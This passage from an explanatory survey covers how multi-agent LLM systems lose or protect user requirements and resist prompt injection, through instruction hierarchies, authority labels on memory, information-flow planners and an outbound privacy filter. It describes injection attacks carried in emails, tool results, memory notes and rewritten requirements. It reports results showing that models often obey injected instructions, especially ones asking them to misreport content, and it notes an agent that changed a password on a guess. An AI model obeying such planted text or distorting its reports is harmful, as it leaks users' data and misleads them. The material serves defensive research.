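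Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field name in 18 relevant builds each, whereas GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in four of 18 builds, but never failed to read attachments in their makers' own harnesses, where the same agent read the specification and wrote the code. Using a stronger model or dividing the work between agents differently could therefore prevent the same fault.

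The audit probably undercounts handoff losses, because it counted the fault as the subagent's if the main agent supplied the field name only after the subagent had written the code. Field names are also weak evidence about losses of business rules or customer preferences, which a main agent may find harder to recognise as essential. Even a perfect handoff would not solve everything, because the main agent often never had the information. Opus 5 obtained 65% of the requirements that the customer could have explained, the most of any model, while human participants obtained 83%.

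### Signing each requirement

A stricter remedy takes the user's requirements out of the agents' hands as far as possible. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested one on a system in which a main agent briefs two workers and a further agent, the merger, combines their proposals into a decision. It works in four steps:

1. The main agent quotes each mandatory requirement from the user's request and translates it into a rule that software can check. A budget limit, for example, can become a maximum for the sum of two settings.
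2. Ordinary code discards any item whose quotation does not appear in the request or whose rule is invalid. It then adds a cryptographic signature to the list, using a key that no model can see.
3. The receiving code checks the signature. If anyone has altered the list on the way, the system stops.
4. The code tests the final decision against every rule. If the decision breaks one, the merger gets a single chance to correct it, after which the system declines to act.

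Chen and colleagues compared this with a structured handoff, in which the main agent lists the requirements in fixed fields but nothing checks the decision. On the small model Qwen3-8B, the share of decisions that violated a requirement fell from 69.4% to 9.0% across three kinds of attack. The table shows results with no attacker and under one of those attacks, in which someone rewrites a requirement as it passes between agents. Where violations and correct decisions add up to less than 100%, the system declined to act or failed in the remaining cases.

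| Model | Handoff | Violations, no attacker | Correct decisions, no attacker | Violations after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Structured | 56.2% | 43.8% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Signed | 14.6% | 43.8% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Structured | 2.8% | 97.2% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Signed | 11.1% | 63.9% | 0% |
| gemma-4-12b | Structured | 8.3% | 91.7% | 100% |
| gemma-4-12b | Signed | 16.7% | 77.8% | 0% |

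The signature blocks every rewritten requirement by design, but it cannot restore the original. When a requirement had been rewritten, the signed system did not act, so it made no correct decisions.

Without an attacker, the benefit comes from the check on the decision, and only Qwen3-8B gained from it. The check turned many of that model's violations into refusals and left its share of correct decisions unchanged. The other two models already rarely violated requirements, and each committed three more violations in 36 tasks with signing because the signed list contained errors that the code enforced. Chen and colleagues did not test whether this increase could be due to chance.

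The first step is therefore the weak point. Qwen3-8B captured about 85% of the requirements correctly and often listed preferences as mandatory. When Chen and colleagues supplied a correct list instead, violations fell to zero. An attacker can exploit the same weakness by adding one line to the request before the main agent reads it, such as one withdrawing a requirement. This attack raised violations with signed lists to 37.5%, 63.9% and 97.2% for the three models, and in every case the list was already wrong when the code signed it.

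Further checks before signing, such as whether the list covers every "must" in the request, blocked all of these violations. They also refused 46%, 11% and 22% of requests that contained no attack, although some of those refusals prevented a violation. Chen and colleagues call this a best case, because some of the words the checks look for came from the attacks.

These findings help explain why the four fields worked perfectly in Sun's control condition, where the experimenters supplied the correct contents. A fixed format protects a requirement only if someone has entered it correctly. When Qwen3-8B had to fill in the fields itself, it violated requirements almost as often with a structured handoff as with free text (56.2% against 62.5%).

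The method also works only for requirements that can be translated into conditions on whole-number settings, so it can't handle an instruction like "leave out the budget figures". A simpler measure is to send the user's original request along with every brief. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment called MasDrift, in which referring each call back to the original request reduced unauthorised actions. Sending the original request would not help if the constraint appeared in a later message, unless the orchestration layer included that message too.

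### When a fresh context is worth the loss

A single agent avoids handoffs, but its context fills up. Constraints can have less influence in a long history, so an agent might follow a constraint more reliably from a short brief that includes it than from the full history.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* by Anchan and Sen, which Chen and colleagues cite, models the point at which the gain from a fresh context exceeds the loss from the handoff. Suppose that a single agent with a crowded context succeeds 60% of the time, and that a subagent succeeds 80% of the time with a complete brief and never with an incomplete one. Handing the task to the subagent then succeeds more often than keeping it with the single agent if more than 75% of briefs are complete. If a task passes through several agents and each handoff independently has a 95% chance of being complete, the chance that all of them are complete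 is 77% for five handoffs, which is still above the threshold, and 74% for six, which is below it.

Comparisons of real systems seldom isolate the effect of dividing work between agents. RobotUse completed 54 of 120 simulated tasks and a rival system that writes code to control the robot completed 46, but the two differ in much more than their use of subagents. In AppSci-Bench, Opus 5 scored 55.7% in the harness that divided the work and 51.7% in Claude Code, where it could do the programming itself. When a step for testing and improving the product was added, it scored 44.7% in the divided harness and 59.1% in Claude Code. Each setting had only three builds per task, so variation between builds may account for much of these differences.

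*Singularity-Bench* (2026) tested this more directly by giving the same models the same job with and without subagents. The models had to build a server that runs a language model, and they were scored on the server's income per hour of processor time. When the instructions required them to delegate at least five tasks, Claude Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09.

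Opus 5.5 gave each subagent that wrote or measured low-level code a graphics processor with a memory limit, so it could test its work before reporting. It barred most subagents from starting the server or stopping other processes. GPT-6.1 Sol assigned its subagents small changes and gave them no access to a graphics processor. When one of them advised that a rewrite was too large to be safe, the main agent accepted the advice and kept the existing design. GPT-6.1 Sol had earned much more when it worked alone, because it rebuilt the engine.

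## How does a model tell whose words it is reading?

Any model that reads a context, including a subagent reading a brief, has to work out how much authority each sentence carries. The orchestration layer can track where each piece of text came from because it assembles the context. But the model receives a single sequence of tokens, in which software has joined the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the tool results. Message roles appear in that sequence only as special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends.

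A model gives more weight to a message marked as the developer's only because it was trained to. The markers themselves do not restrict anything, whereas an operating system stops an ordinary program from changing protected files, whatever the program requests. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare a model without such training to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges.

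### A request inside an email

Suppose one of the ten emails on Project X comes from a supplier and contains the sentence "Please copy our sales team on any summary." The supplier wrote this for the user, who can agree or ignore it. In the model's context, the sentence appears near the user's request to send a summary to the manager, and the two have similar wording and the same subject. If the model adds the supplier's sales team as a recipient, it sends the company's plans to the supplier without a decision from anyone with authority.

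This is *prompt injection*: the model has mistaken outside text for an instruction. The supplier meant no harm, but an attacker can write such a sentence deliberately. Wallace and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that forwards a user's whole inbox because of a sentence in a received message. (They also use the term for users who try to override a developer's instructions.)

The email assistant is especially exposed because it can read private data, receives text from strangers and can send messages out. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) call this combination the "lethal trifecta", a term from Simon Willison. They point out that the risk of a mailbox search depends on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

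Models also pick up cues about the speaker from the style of the text. In training data, style nearly always matches the role marker, since text marked as the user's tends to look like questions and text marked as reasoning tends to look like analysis. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical neutral passages inside five different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. When marker and style conflicted, style had the stronger effect on how the model represented the speaker.

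*When Context Gets Root* (2026) treats labelling text with the correct marker as a security requirement, because training leads a model to give more influence to text under a privileged marker. If the orchestration layer puts outside text under the developer's marker, a well-trained model will follow that text more readily than a poorly trained one.

### The instruction hierarchy

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI set out the *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks system messages above user messages and user messages above tool results. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the higher-ranked source in a conflict. The model was still meant to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones, such as a customer's request that a sales assistant speak Spanish. To teach this, the researchers split longer requests into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained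 the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For instructions that did not fit, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen them. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, although the model also refused some harmless requests.

OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the current rule with sets. Let B(0) be all possible responses, and let C(i) be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counted from the top. Then

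B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if the two sets overlap, and B(i) = B(i−1) if they do not.

Each role can narrow the choice that the roles above it have left. An instruction that would leave no permissible response has no effect.

Suppose the email assistant's developer allows mail only to addresses within the company. This rule excludes every response that emails an outside address, and the user's request narrows the rest to those that send the manager a summary. None of the remaining responses copies in the supplier's sales team, so the supplier's sentence has no effect. Without the developer's rule, the outcome is less clear, because one email can go to both the manager and the sales team. The supplier's sentence then conflicts with the user's request only if "send it to my manager" means "and to nobody else". Taken literally, the formula allows the assistant to copy in the sales team.

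Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that the model should ignore any instruction in a web page or tool result. That is safer, but users sometimes want the model to follow such instructions, as in "do what Anna asks in her last message".

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicting instructions that another model kept rewriting to make it fail, and used short programs to grade the answers. Average robustness over 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Robustness against human testers who adapted their attacks to the model's answers rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so these attacks still worked nearly 12% of the time. The trained model did not improve at handling conflicts between system and developer messages, and it did slightly worse in comparisons of ordinary chat answers.

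### How well models follow it

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations, five times each, on 2,323 conflicts between instruction sources. In some, the user asked for something the system message ruled out, and in the others, a tool result contained an instruction the user had not given. The table shows how often some of the models upheld the higher-ranked source. The last two columns show the effect of a warning in the system message about instructions in tool results.

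| Model | System message against user | User against tool result, all tests | User against tool result, no warning | User against tool result, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| GLM 5 | 86.3% | 71.9% | 61.4% | 83.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% | 31.0% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 28.6% | 40.2% |
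| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% |

Models differ widely. A warning nearly tripled Grok 4.20's score but did nothing for Qwen 3, so developers have to test whether one works with their model. Grok 4.20 also shows that a model can uphold the system message against users and still be easy to redirect through a tool result.

Models resisted instructions to take harmful actions better than instructions to distort their answers. When a tool result contained an instruction to close other customers' support tickets, models complied in 6% of cases on average, but when the instruction was to misreport the result's contents, they complied in more than half. The email assistant may therefore be more likely to write a misleading summary than to forward the inbox.

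McCauley and colleagues work for HiddenLayer, a security company. Their injected instructions came from fixed templates, so a score of 100% shows resistance to those templates but gives little evidence of resistance to an attacker who adapts. A model could also pass without completing the user's task.

Such tests do not show which cue a model relied on, because a system message differs from a tool result in its role marker, in its position and often in a heading that names the source. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) varied these three cues separately while keeping the wording of each instruction fixed. In its 1,080 tasks, up to five sources gave incompatible instructions, such as different capitalisation for the same field name. A program checked which instruction was followed in each of almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models.

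The order of messages often mattered more than their rank. Qwen3-14B, without extended reasoning, followed the later of two messages 89% of the time. It followed the user's instruction over one in a tool result in only 53% of replies, barely above chance. When a policy in the system message came first and conflicted with a later instruction, every Qwen model followed the later instruction in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted at all.

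When choosing a tool or a file, every model followed a policy less often if it was in the system message than if it was at the start of a user message, under a heading that named its source. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points, even though the instruction hierarchy ranks system messages above user messages. The models mentioned a conflict in fewer than 3% of cases, so a user would seldom learn of one. The results may not carry over to the strongest commercial models, because the largest model tested had 122 billion parameters and most of the choices were harmless.

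*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports a similar split among eight models, some of which favoured the system message, some the user and some neither. Llama-3.1-8B usually followed the user, but a simple readout of its internal activity indicated which of the two it would follow. Adjusting that activity raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. The test covered only four conflicts, but it suggests that the model represents a conflict internally even when it resolves that conflict wrongly.

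A handful of roles may also be too few. In a group chat, for example, administrators and ordinary members may all write under the user role. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tagged each instruction with a numerical rank, using up to 12 ranks, and the best models passed fewer than half of 853 tasks. The scoring was strict, since a coding task had six style rules on average and breaking one meant failure. A model that followed each rule 86% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only 40% of the time. The effect of formatting is harder to excuse. Writing the ranks in a different format lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than 8%.

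### Tool descriptions

Under the Model Context Protocol, the developer of a tool server writes the descriptions of its tools, and the model has to use them to decide when and how to call each one. Wallace et al. and Guo et al. both list tool definitions as part of the system message, so text written by an outside developer can reach the model with the highest priority.

Servers can also supply *annotations*, which the orchestration layer can use to decide when to ask for approval. Four are yes-or-no hints about whether a tool only reads data, destroys data, is safe to call repeatedly or reaches outside systems. If a server supplies none, the protocol defaults to the riskier answer for each.

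Under the November 2025 specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025), applications should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour, including annotations, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A draft of the specification uses the same wording, and both versions state that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. Its main changes, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), are a simpler, stateless core and stricter authorisation.

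When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an application could use a flag known to be untrustworthy. A server can declare a tool read-only and still use it to delete files. The maintainers recommend sandboxing or network controls when developers need a guarantee, and they report that most applications treat a server as trusted once it is installed.

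The rule also applies only to the application, which should distrust a tool's description but still has to show it to the model if the model is to use the tool. Unless the orchestration layer adds a warning or rewrites the text, the model has no indication that the application distrusts the description.

### What happens to sources in long-term memory

Role markers last only as long as the context that contains them. Many agents also keep a long-term memory of short notes that a model writes from past conversations. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies how writing these notes affects information about sources. Suppose a note reads "The user lives in Seattle". The user may have said so, or the claim may come from someone else's document. Only the user's own statement would justify changing the address on an account, but the note is the same in both cases.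 Zhan and colleagues call this loss of the limits on a claim's use *authority collapse*. It can happen even when the claim is true and nobody is attacking the system.

Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations. Both conversations in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later request. The user stated the claim in one, while in the other it came from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. The researchers then tested each of seven ways of writing notes, most adapted from widely used memory products, with seven models.

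Authority collapse occurred at least once in 48 of the 49 combinations, at rates from 2.6% to 44.3% of the claims that lacked the user's authority. On average, 17.8% of these claims lost their limits, 8.2% kept them, and 74.0% did not appear in the notes. The one combination without a collapse omitted every such claim. When Zhan and colleagues marked the claims so that the models would keep them, 55.8% lost their limits. Adding an instruction to record the speaker and any endorsement reduced this to 9.9%.

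To measure the consequences, they gave seven models a ready-made note and a request that depended on it. The table shows how often the models took the action with and without the original source's permission.

| What the agent received | Acted without authority | Acted with authority |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim and a general warning about unreliable memories | 26.2% | 26.1% |
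| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim and a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words and a correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

With the claim alone, the notes were the same in both cases, so by the data processing inequality agents could not tell the cases apart, and they acted about equally often in each. The general warning made agents act less often but no more selectively. Naming the source in words made the notes differ again, but agents made little use of the difference. A label may work better because it classifies the claim's authority directly, whereas a phrase like "according to a supplier" leaves the agent to work out what follows. A model can still disregard the label, and GPT-5.4 mini acted without authority in 33.1% of cases even when the label was correct.

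In a test of the whole process, a model identified the message that best supported each note, and a fixed rule turned that message's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while successful authorised actions went from 139 to 140. The test covered a single pipeline, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the notes and acted on them. The policy was also simple, since no tool result could authorise an action, and a company that trusts some of its own databases would need finer rules. Labels also cannot restore claims missing from the notes, and the model had kept only 256 of the 350 claims that users had made themselves.

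### Notes made from other notes

Labels are harder to preserve when an agent writes a new note after reading several older ones. Label-based planners like the one by Costa and colleagues track labels during a run, but *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) points out that these labels do not carry over when the model writes a new memory from labelled material. In a later run, the note appears as the agent's own. A cryptographic signature would correctly identify the agent as the writer but would not show what it had read.

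MemLineage, published in May 2026, keeps a record of descent:

1. The software signs each memory entry with the writer's key and adds it to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.
2. It records which earlier entries influenced the new one and gives each link a weight for the strength of the influence.
3. It marks an entry as untrusted if a chain of links leads back to an outside source and every link in the chain reaches a set threshold.
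4. Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, it checks the entries behind the action and refuses if one of them is untrusted. The agent can still use those entries for harmless purposes.

The guarantee depends on the weights, which are estimates. In one of Ouyang and Hou's examples, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later weight is 0.7 times the previous one, so the fifth is about 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 catches a note one step from its source but misses one five steps away. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of 0.10 or less for chains of that length. A lower threshold presumably also marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

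In a simulation with three scripted types of attack, signatures alone stopped one type and MemLineage stopped all three. Ouyang and Hou also ran a real model on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Without a defence, one attack succeeded under the default settings. All six succeeded when they deliberately made the setup vulnerable, and none did with MemLineage. Six cases can show that the mechanism works, but Ouyang and Hou left testing it against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

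### Training and enforcement compared

Training can protect against injected instructions in any wording because it works on meaning. A trained model may recognise that the supplier's sentence is a request to the user, and also that "do what Anna asks" makes Anna's request legitimate, a distinction a fixed rule cannot make. But this protection is probabilistic. If a model resists 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Training also cannot correct a wrong marker.

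Software can guarantee that text with a specific label never leads to a specific action. For example, it can block any payment based on a memory labeled untrusted. The guarantee holds however persuasive the text is, as long as the label is correct. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment in which one planted line of text defeated a check that relied on statements inside tool results about where they came from. Tying each result to the call that produced it fixed this. Labels also have to stay attached to the text through every summary and handoff. If a model assigns the labels, an attacker can target that model too, because it reads the same untrusted text as the agent.

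The orchestration layer can identify the source of everything in the context but cannot determine which parts led the model to make its request. It has to estimate their influence, as MemLineage does, or assume that the least trusted source influenced the request. Zhan and colleagues tested the second option by giving every note the least trusted label of any source in the conversation. Unauthorised and authorised actions both fell to 5.1%, so most of the benefit of having a memory was lost.

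Enforcement is the better protection for the email assistant's recipient field, because software can require the address to come from the staff directory or the user's own words. The body of the summary is harder to protect. If the supplier's email asks the assistant to describe a late delivery as on time, a rule about sources helps little, because the user wanted the supplier's emails in the summary. Protection then depends mostly on the model's training, and McCauley and colleagues found that misreporting on request was one of the tests where models did worst.

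## Can withholding information from a layer make a system safer?

Withholding outside text from the model that chooses a system's actions may make the system safer, because language models do not reliably ignore instructions in such text, and a model cannot follow instructions it has never read. Extra information would not harm an ideal controller, which could ignore whatever it did not need. However, outside text often contains facts that the task requires, so withholding it can also stop the system from doing its job.

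*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go and what it may influence. Computer scientists developed the method in the 1970s, and Costa and colleagues at Microsoft adapted it to AI agents in 2025 in a planner called FIDES.

### How labels combine

FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The *integrity* label records whether the source is trusted. The *confidentiality* label either marks the data as "public" or "secret" or lists who may read it.

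Data made from several sources takes the stricter label of each kind. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. In symbols, if z comes from x and y, then

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y),

where ℓ is the label and ⊔, the *join*, gives the least strict label that is at least as strict as both.

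The context also has a label, the join of the labels of everything in it. FIDES gives this label to everything the model writes, because any part of the context may have influenced that text. One untrusted email therefore makes all the model's later requests untrusted, even those unrelated to it.

Before the orchestration layer runs a tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules:

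- *Trusted action*: a call with consequences may run only if the model requested it from a trusted context.
- *Permitted flow*: a call that sends data out may run only if every recipient may read that data.

In the tests, an email could go out if its recipients were already allowed to read the data, since it would reveal no secret to them. It could also go out if the request came from a trusted context, since the user presumably wanted the disclosure.

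### The email request, label by label

Suppose nine of the ten emails on Project X went to the whole team, including the manager, while the supplier sent the tenth only to the user. The emails are untrusted, and only its sender and recipients may read each one. The staff directory is trusted and public. The table shows the label of the planning model's context after each step. The basic planner puts every result into the context, while FIDES keeps untrusted results out.

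| Step | Basic planner | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| The search returns ten emails | Untrusted, user only | Trusted, public |
| The directory returns the manager's address | Untrusted, user only | Trusted, public |
| A model writes the summary | Untrusted, user only | Trusted, public |
| The planning model asks to send it | Blocked | Allowed |

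With the basic planner, the context becomes untrusted as soon as the emails arrive. Only the user may read the context, because only the user may read all ten emails. The directory is trusted, but a tool result also takes on the label of the request that produced it, and the model made this request after reading the emails. The final call fails both rules, because it comes from an untrusted context and the manager may not read the supplier's email.

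The same check would stop an email to the supplier's sales team, so the policy prevents the attack, but it also blocks what the user asked for. If the supplier had copied in the manager, the permitted-flow rule would have allowed the summary to go to the manager, and the sales team would still have received nothing.

### Passing on text without reading it

FIDES avoids the block with selective variable passing, which gives the planning model a variable name in place of the data. The orchestration layer hides only the fields of a tool result that are labeled more strictly than the context, so the model may see a trusted date while the subject and body stay hidden.

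To get a summary, the planning model sends the variable to a second model, which can read the emails but has no tools. Simon Willison proposed this "Dual LLM pattern" in 2023. The orchestration layer stores the summary in another variable, labeled "untrusted" and "user only". The planning model then generates a call to send an email to the manager's address with that variable as the body. The planning model's context is still trusted, so the call satisfies the trusted-action rule, and the user's request counts as permission to show the manager the supplier's information.

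The supplier's sentence now reaches only the second model, which cannot add a recipient. The sentence can still affect the summary. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email containing instructions to produce an empty summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026), a set of machine-checked proofs about agent designs, likewise treats an injection in the two-model pattern as able to corrupt an answer but not to add a tool call. Dividing the work also means that a constraint, such as leaving out the budget figures, can get lost in the handoff between models.

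Sometimes the planning model needs information from the hidden data to choose the next step. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if the emails contain a meeting request. Opening the emails would make the planning model's context untrusted, so it can instead have the second model check them and open only a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the date, time and participants into fixed fields, which the planning model passes to the calendar tool without opening them.

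A yes or no answer carries at most 1 bit, and a choice among three options carries at most 1.6 bits. Free text of 42 characters, the length of the supplier's sentence, can carry about 200 bits even if it uses only 26 letters and a space, which is enough for a complete instruction. FIDES therefore records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text.

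Even one bit can do harm, because an attacker who induces a false "yes" makes the agent create an event. The attacker may also choose the guests, since the details come from the same email. The limit restricts which steps the attacker can cause but not how much damage a permitted step can do. Repeated questions also add up, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) points out that the evaluation of FIDES did not use this exception, so its results provide no evidence on how safe the exception is.

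### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

Hiding data rules out some tasks, and Costa and colleagues define this limit formally. Let D be the set of possible states of the data, such as all the to-do lists a user might have. For a task t and a state d, let ⟦t⟧(d) be the set of all sequences of tool calls, each ending in a response to the user, that solve the task. Queries to a model do not count as steps. The task is *data independent* if

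⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D,

which means that at least one sequence works for every possible state. A planner *realises* the task with a given model if, for every d in D, the sequence it actually produces belongs to ⟦t⟧(d).

Suppose today's to-do list contains either "email Anna" or "book a room". No single sequence completes both lists, so the intersection is empty and the task is data dependent. A planning model that sees only the name of a variable receives the same input in both cases. Unless it chooses at random, it produces the same sequence both times, which is wrong for at least one list, and a random choice will sometimes be wrong too. The planner therefore cannot realise the task, however capable the model is.

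A fixed set of options helps if the developer can list the possible steps in advance, such as "schedule a meeting" or "forward the email". But a to-do list can contain almost anything, so the planning model has to read it. The model's context then becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks any later step that requires a trusted context.

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading more strictly. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planning model turns the user's request into a program and never receives the values that the program produces. A second model interprets outside text but cannot change the program. Each value carries a record of its origin and permitted recipients. Software checks this record against a separate policy for each tool, so a policy can require that an email address come from a trusted source.

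A CaMeL program can contain conditions and loops, so it can check a hidden rating and book a hotel only if the rating is above 4. However, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) notes that two-model designs cannot handle tasks whose steps appear only in untrusted data. FIDES does let the planning model open the data, if it accepts the restrictions that follow. *Twin Agent* (2026) says planning in advance works less well for long tasks such as software engineering, because agents have to keep inspecting results and revising their approach.

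### What security costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, which simulates office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both released in 2024 and since replaced by much stronger models. The attacker knew the agent's tools and planted instructions in outside data.

With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. Those 21 still succeeded because the planning model could open a variable and follow what it read. With policy checks on, no attack succeeded against either planner. The policies stop the attacks, and hiding lets the agent complete some tasks the policies would otherwise block.

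The figure of zero successful attacks depends on a manual review, because AgentDojo's own program counted three against FIDES. Costa and colleagues excluded cases in which the software had blocked the call, the policy allowed the action, or the injection changed only the wording of an answer. The last exclusion makes sense for a system designed to protect actions, but a user might well care if an injection planted a hotel recommendation in an answer.

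The next table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four settings.

| Model | Planner | Policies off | Policies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 84.3% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 60.6% | 50.0% |
| o1 | Basic | 84.0% | 44.4% |
| o1 | FIDES | 77.6% | 60.8% |

With policies on, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16 points more with o1. With policies off, it did worse than the basic planner, by 6.3% with o1, the figure given in the paper's summary, and by 23.7 points with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o loss was partly because GPT-4o confused variable names and did not consistently use the second model. Better models should reduce this part of the loss.

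A developer who has no protection yet would be switching from the basic planner with policies off to FIDES with policies on. With o1, this lowers task completion from 84.0% to 60.8%. Some of this loss would remain even with a perfect model, because more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are data dependent. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action rule is meant to prevent.

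A model without access to the data may also guess. In one banking task, a planner that could not read payment descriptions identified a New Year's gift by finding the only payment dated 1 January. In another, FIDES changed the user's password after judging from the amount alone that a payment was suspicious. The password change broke no rule because the model had not read any untrusted text.

#### Checking the whole plan first

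SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, applies stricter checks. The planning model writes a complete plan for each request, software checks the plan before any tool runs, and no result goes back to the planning model.

SPA's check covers a kind of leak that FIDES allows. Suppose an agent books a clinic visit only if a hidden test result is positive. Anyone who sees the booking can infer the result, even if the request doesn't contain it. FIDES guarantees only *explicit secrecy*, which covers the data that calls carry but not what an observer can infer from the choice of calls. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive. In SPA, a step that depends on a condition takes on the condition's label, so the check can reject the booking.

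SPA also checks every argument of a call, while the trusted-action rule in the FIDES tests checked only the call itself. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who has an agent retrieve an invoice on Monday and asks it to pay the invoice on Tuesday. An attacker could redirect the payment by changing the account number, without planting an instruction. The FIDES test policy would let the planning model pass the hidden number to the payment tool. SPA keeps the number's "untrusted" label until Tuesday and rejects the plan if the tool requires trusted input. It would then also refuse to pay a genuine invoice from the same source.

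With the small model gpt-5.4-nano, SPA's strict label checks lowered the share of AgentDojo tasks it completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. The checks rejected about half the plans and reduced successful attacks from four (0.4%) to zero.

The test probably understates the benefit of withholding information, so losing 24 points to stop four attacks may be a better trade than it looks. Planning in advance already defeats most planted instructions, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack only weakly tests delayed attacks through stored data. All their configurations planned in advance, so the results also do not show how many attacks an ordinary agent with the same model would have allowed.

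#### Counting approvals

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing these systems by the tasks they complete misses a benefit. Many agents already ask a person to approve every consequential action. With labels, the software needs to ask only when it cannot establish that an action complies with the policy. Fewer requests also reduce the risk that users approve them without reading them.

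PRUDENTIA, a planner from February 2026, builds on FIDES. It gives the planning model information about the labels and policies, and prompts the model to justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also prompt the user to *endorse* untrusted data, which changes the data's label to "trusted". If an email contains ten to-do items, one endorsement can replace ten approvals.

PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval when using o3-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. With the same model, FIDES completed 50.1%, and an agent that asks for approval of every consequential action completed 24.3%. With the related model o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES over all successful tasks (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%).

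These figures assume that people approve harmless actions and stop harmful ones. Endorsement makes this assumption more important. If a user endorses an email without noticing an injected instruction, the instruction enters the context as trusted text, and the agent can act on it without further approval.

### Checking what leaves the system

An agent can also disclose private data without an injected instruction. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) studied how outsiders obtain someone's private data from a personal agent through ordinary-looking requests, for example by presenting the disclosure as part of a shared project. Many defences rely on the agent's model to recognise a privacy question. Shim and colleagues argue that this is a structural weakness, because the outsider influences the conversation the model is judging.

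FlowSeal, a defence that appeared in September 2026, lets the agent's model access the private data but passes every outgoing message or edit through separate software. The software tracks which protected records the agent has read. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, the software sends those records and the proposed text to a second model, which returns only "safe" or "blocked". The second model does not receive the conversation, so an outsider's framing can reach it only through the proposed text.

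Against the shared-project attack, FlowSeal leaked 0.5% of private items, compared with 52.2% for an earlier prompt-based defence. Across all the simulated attacks, it leaked between 0 and 3.3%. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 75.9%. However, when the data's owner was willing to consent, FlowSeal made only 32.7% of the disclosures it should have, compared with 61 to 86% for the other defences. Its agent asked for consent less often.

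FlowSeal's guarantee depends on the model that compares the records with the proposed text. The confidentiality proof explicitly excludes cases where this model wrongly answers "safe". When Shim and colleagues replaced the model with a rule that blocked everything to unknown recipients, the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. With a rule that allowed everything, 24.9% of private items leaked.

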